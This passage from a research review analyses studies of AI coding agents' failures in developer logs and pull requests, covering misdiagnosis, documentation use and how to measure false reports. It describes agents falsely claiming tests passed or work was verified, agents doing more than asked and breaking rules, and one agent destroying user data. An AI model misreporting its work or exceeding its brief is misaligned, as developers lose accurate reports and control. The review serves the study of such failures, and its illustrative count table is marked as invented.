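| Misdiagnosed the problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Used a command or tool incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

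One developer asked whether a page could have pagination. The agent made the page load more items as the user scrolled, and the developer had to ask how to get to the next page. Another developer asked why a slide was in landscape format. The agent changed the format instead of explaining, but the developer wanted the whole presentation in landscape.

Broken rules and misreported work make up a larger share of episodes in terminal sessions than in editor sessions, but both occur less often per user message. Terminal sessions had 5.1 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 13.2 in editor sessions. Multiplying these figures by the shares in the table gives roughly 2.5 broken rules per 100 messages in the terminal and 4.3 in the editor. For misreported work, the rates are about 1.4 and 2.7.

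Even these rates do not show that editor agents are worse, because people use terminal agents for broader tasks and may send several messages without checking the code. The agents and models also differ. Someone working in an editor can fix a small error by hand, which would keep it out of the data. Tang and colleagues repeated the comparison with SpecStory sessions alone and found the same pattern in the shares, so the difference does not come only from combining two datasets. They did not compare individual products.

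GPT-5.4 also labelled the harm each episode caused. It labelled 90.5% as losing the developer only effort or trust, and 8.4% as causing damage that was easy to reverse. It labelled eleven episodes as causing damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data. These labels were the least accurate in the study and matched the experts' in only 64 of 100 test episodes. If GPT-5.4 labelled about 90 of those 100 "effort or trust only", as it did in the full data, the experts can have chosen that label for at most about 74, which is the 64 matches plus the 10 or so episodes that GPT-5.4 labelled differently. The 90.5% is therefore probably too high, though the experts may have judged some of the other episodes impossible to assess rather than damaging.

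Only 9.3% of episodes had a resolution in the log. In 91.5% of the resolved episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Tang and colleagues take this as a sign that safety depends on developers' oversight, but the result follows partly from how they define an episode. A mistake that the agent corrects before the developer comments usually isn't counted.

The rate of misalignment per message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, while broken rules and misreported work grew as a share of episodes. The trend for broken rules was also significant in editor and terminal sessions separately. The trend for misreported work was not significant in either, so its overall rise may partly reflect the growing number of terminal sessions, where misreporting makes up a larger share of episodes.

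Baumann and colleagues report a far higher rate of friction than Tang and colleagues, although part of Tang and colleagues' terminal data comes from SWE-chat. In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, developers pushed back against the agent after about 46% of prompts, while Tang and colleagues found 5.1 episodes per 100 messages in terminal sessions. The two studies count different things. A developer who complains four times about the same broken button produces four instances of pushback but probably one episode. Pushback also includes corrections that only add missing information. Measuring how often developers are annoyed therefore requires a different count from measuring how often agents fail.

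### Following documentation from the log to the pull request

Gao and Chen used both kinds of data to study how agents deal with documentation, such as instructions, plans and reference guides. They examined 557 SWE-chat sessions to see what agents read and wrote while working, and 33,097 AIDev pull requests to see what they changed in the end.

In the sessions, 60.5% of agents' 3,033 interactions with documentation involved files meant for agents. These were mainly instructions for working on the project and agents' own notes and plans. Reference guides to programming interfaces, which documentation researchers have studied extensively, accounted for 1.3%. After consulting documentation, agents ran a test within their next three actions 0.5% of the time, compared with 2.2% after other actions.

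Agents changed documentation in 41.5% of the AIDev pull requests. When they changed code and documentation in separate commits, the code came first 82.5% of the time. The pull requests show how common documentation changes are in finished proposals, which a session log alone could not, but they don't show which files the agent read beforehand.

The two datasets complement each other here, but neither can be used to confirm the other's figures, because they cover different projects and use different units. Gao and Chen therefore never combine percentages from the two. Researchers also cannot follow an agent from a document it read in SWE-chat to the resulting pull request in AIDev. AgentLogs would allow this, because it links each session to its pull request.

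The main weakness is that no person checked the document-type labels. Rules based on file names left 54% of the interactions unclassified, so a language model labelled 500 file paths that covered nearly all of these. The category for agents' own notes, a quarter of all the interactions, depends on the model's labels. Gao and Chen call its exact share provisional and recommend that two people label 200 to 300 interactions. They are more confident that the category exists and is large, because this is clear from the file names.

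The study also shows how analysis software can miss an agent's behaviour entirely. One group of agents edited files through typed commands instead of a separate editing tool, and they appeared never to touch documentation until Gao and Chen changed the analysis software to read file names inside those commands. A researcher comparing agents should read a few raw logs from each before accepting a count of zero.

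Having many data points from the same project also matters more here than in most chat datasets. One repository contributed 8,911 of the pull requests. Treating each pull request as independent gives a 95% interval of 41.0% to 42.1% for the 41.5% figure. Resampling whole repositories widens the interval to 35.8% to 45.4%.

### Checking a report of work the agent had not done

A developer might say in an interview, "It told me the tests had passed, but it had never run them." The three kinds of record can confirm different claims in this statement.

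| Claim | Chat | Session log | Pull request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reported that the tests passed | Yes, in its exact words | Yes, in its exact words | Only if the description repeats the report |
| It had not run them | No, unless it admits this later | Yes, if the log is complete and contains no test run | No |
| The code did not work | Only through the developer's complaint or a pasted error | Often, through error messages and test results | Often, because researchers can run the code and read the reviews |
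| The agent knew the report was false | No | Perhaps, if its reasoning text mentions it | No |

Test results in a pull request can't establish whether an agent told the truth about testing its code. GitHub can run a project's tests automatically after the agent submits its work, and they might fail there even though they passed when the agent ran them earlier. If they pass, that would show that the code worked, but the agent could still have falsely claimed to have tested it.

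In one example from Tang and colleagues, a developer asked an agent to check again that every part of a task was complete and working. The agent answered that all ten parts were in place and said it had verified them by running the code. When the developer tried the feature, a database error showed that a column was missing. From the conversation alone, a reader can confirm that the agent called the work complete and that the feature then failed, but can't tell whether the agent skipped the check, ran one that did not cover this feature, or tested a different copy of the database. Tang and colleagues classify the episode as misreported work with an unknown cause, as they do for almost half of the episodes in that category.

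The tool calls could distinguish between these explanations, but only if the record is complete. The agent may have run the tests in an earlier session, used a script whose name does not mention tests, or passed the job to a second agent with its own log. GPT-5.4 thousands of times mistook a gap in the log for proof that an agent had done nothing. The easiest first step is to ask the interviewee for the log and find the moment they described, because people misremember, and the agent may have said only that the tests "should pass".

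To measure how common the behaviour is, a researcher needs a count that doesn't depend on complaints. They could randomly sample AgentLogs sessions in which the agent's final message includes a claim that the tests passed, then look for the last test run in each log. The results below are invented.

| What the log shows | Sessions |
|---|---|
| The tests passed after the agent's last change to the code | 440 |
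| The tests passed, but the agent then changed the code again | 35 |
| The last test run failed | 10 |
| No test run | 15 |
| Total | 500 |

If someone then reads the 15 logs with no test run and finds that six of the agents ran the tests through a script, nine logs remain. Adding the ten failed runs gives 19 false reports, or 3.8% of the claims. Including the 35 agents that relied on an out-of-date test would raise the figure to 10.8%. Whether those 35 reports count as false depends on the definition, so the researcher should choose one before counting. The interviewee's complaint would fall under the narrower definition, which excludes them.

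Published figures on misreported work vary even more. Tang and colleagues' 22.6% is a share of episodes in which something had already gone wrong. It amounts to about 3,640 episodes in 20,574 sessions, so at most 18% of sessions included misreported work. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis in which the research organisation Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Both results could be right, because they use different definitions and cover different sessions.

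A count based on test runs would also include false reports that the developer believed. Tang and colleagues leave these out because the developer did not object to them, and interviewees could not describe them either.
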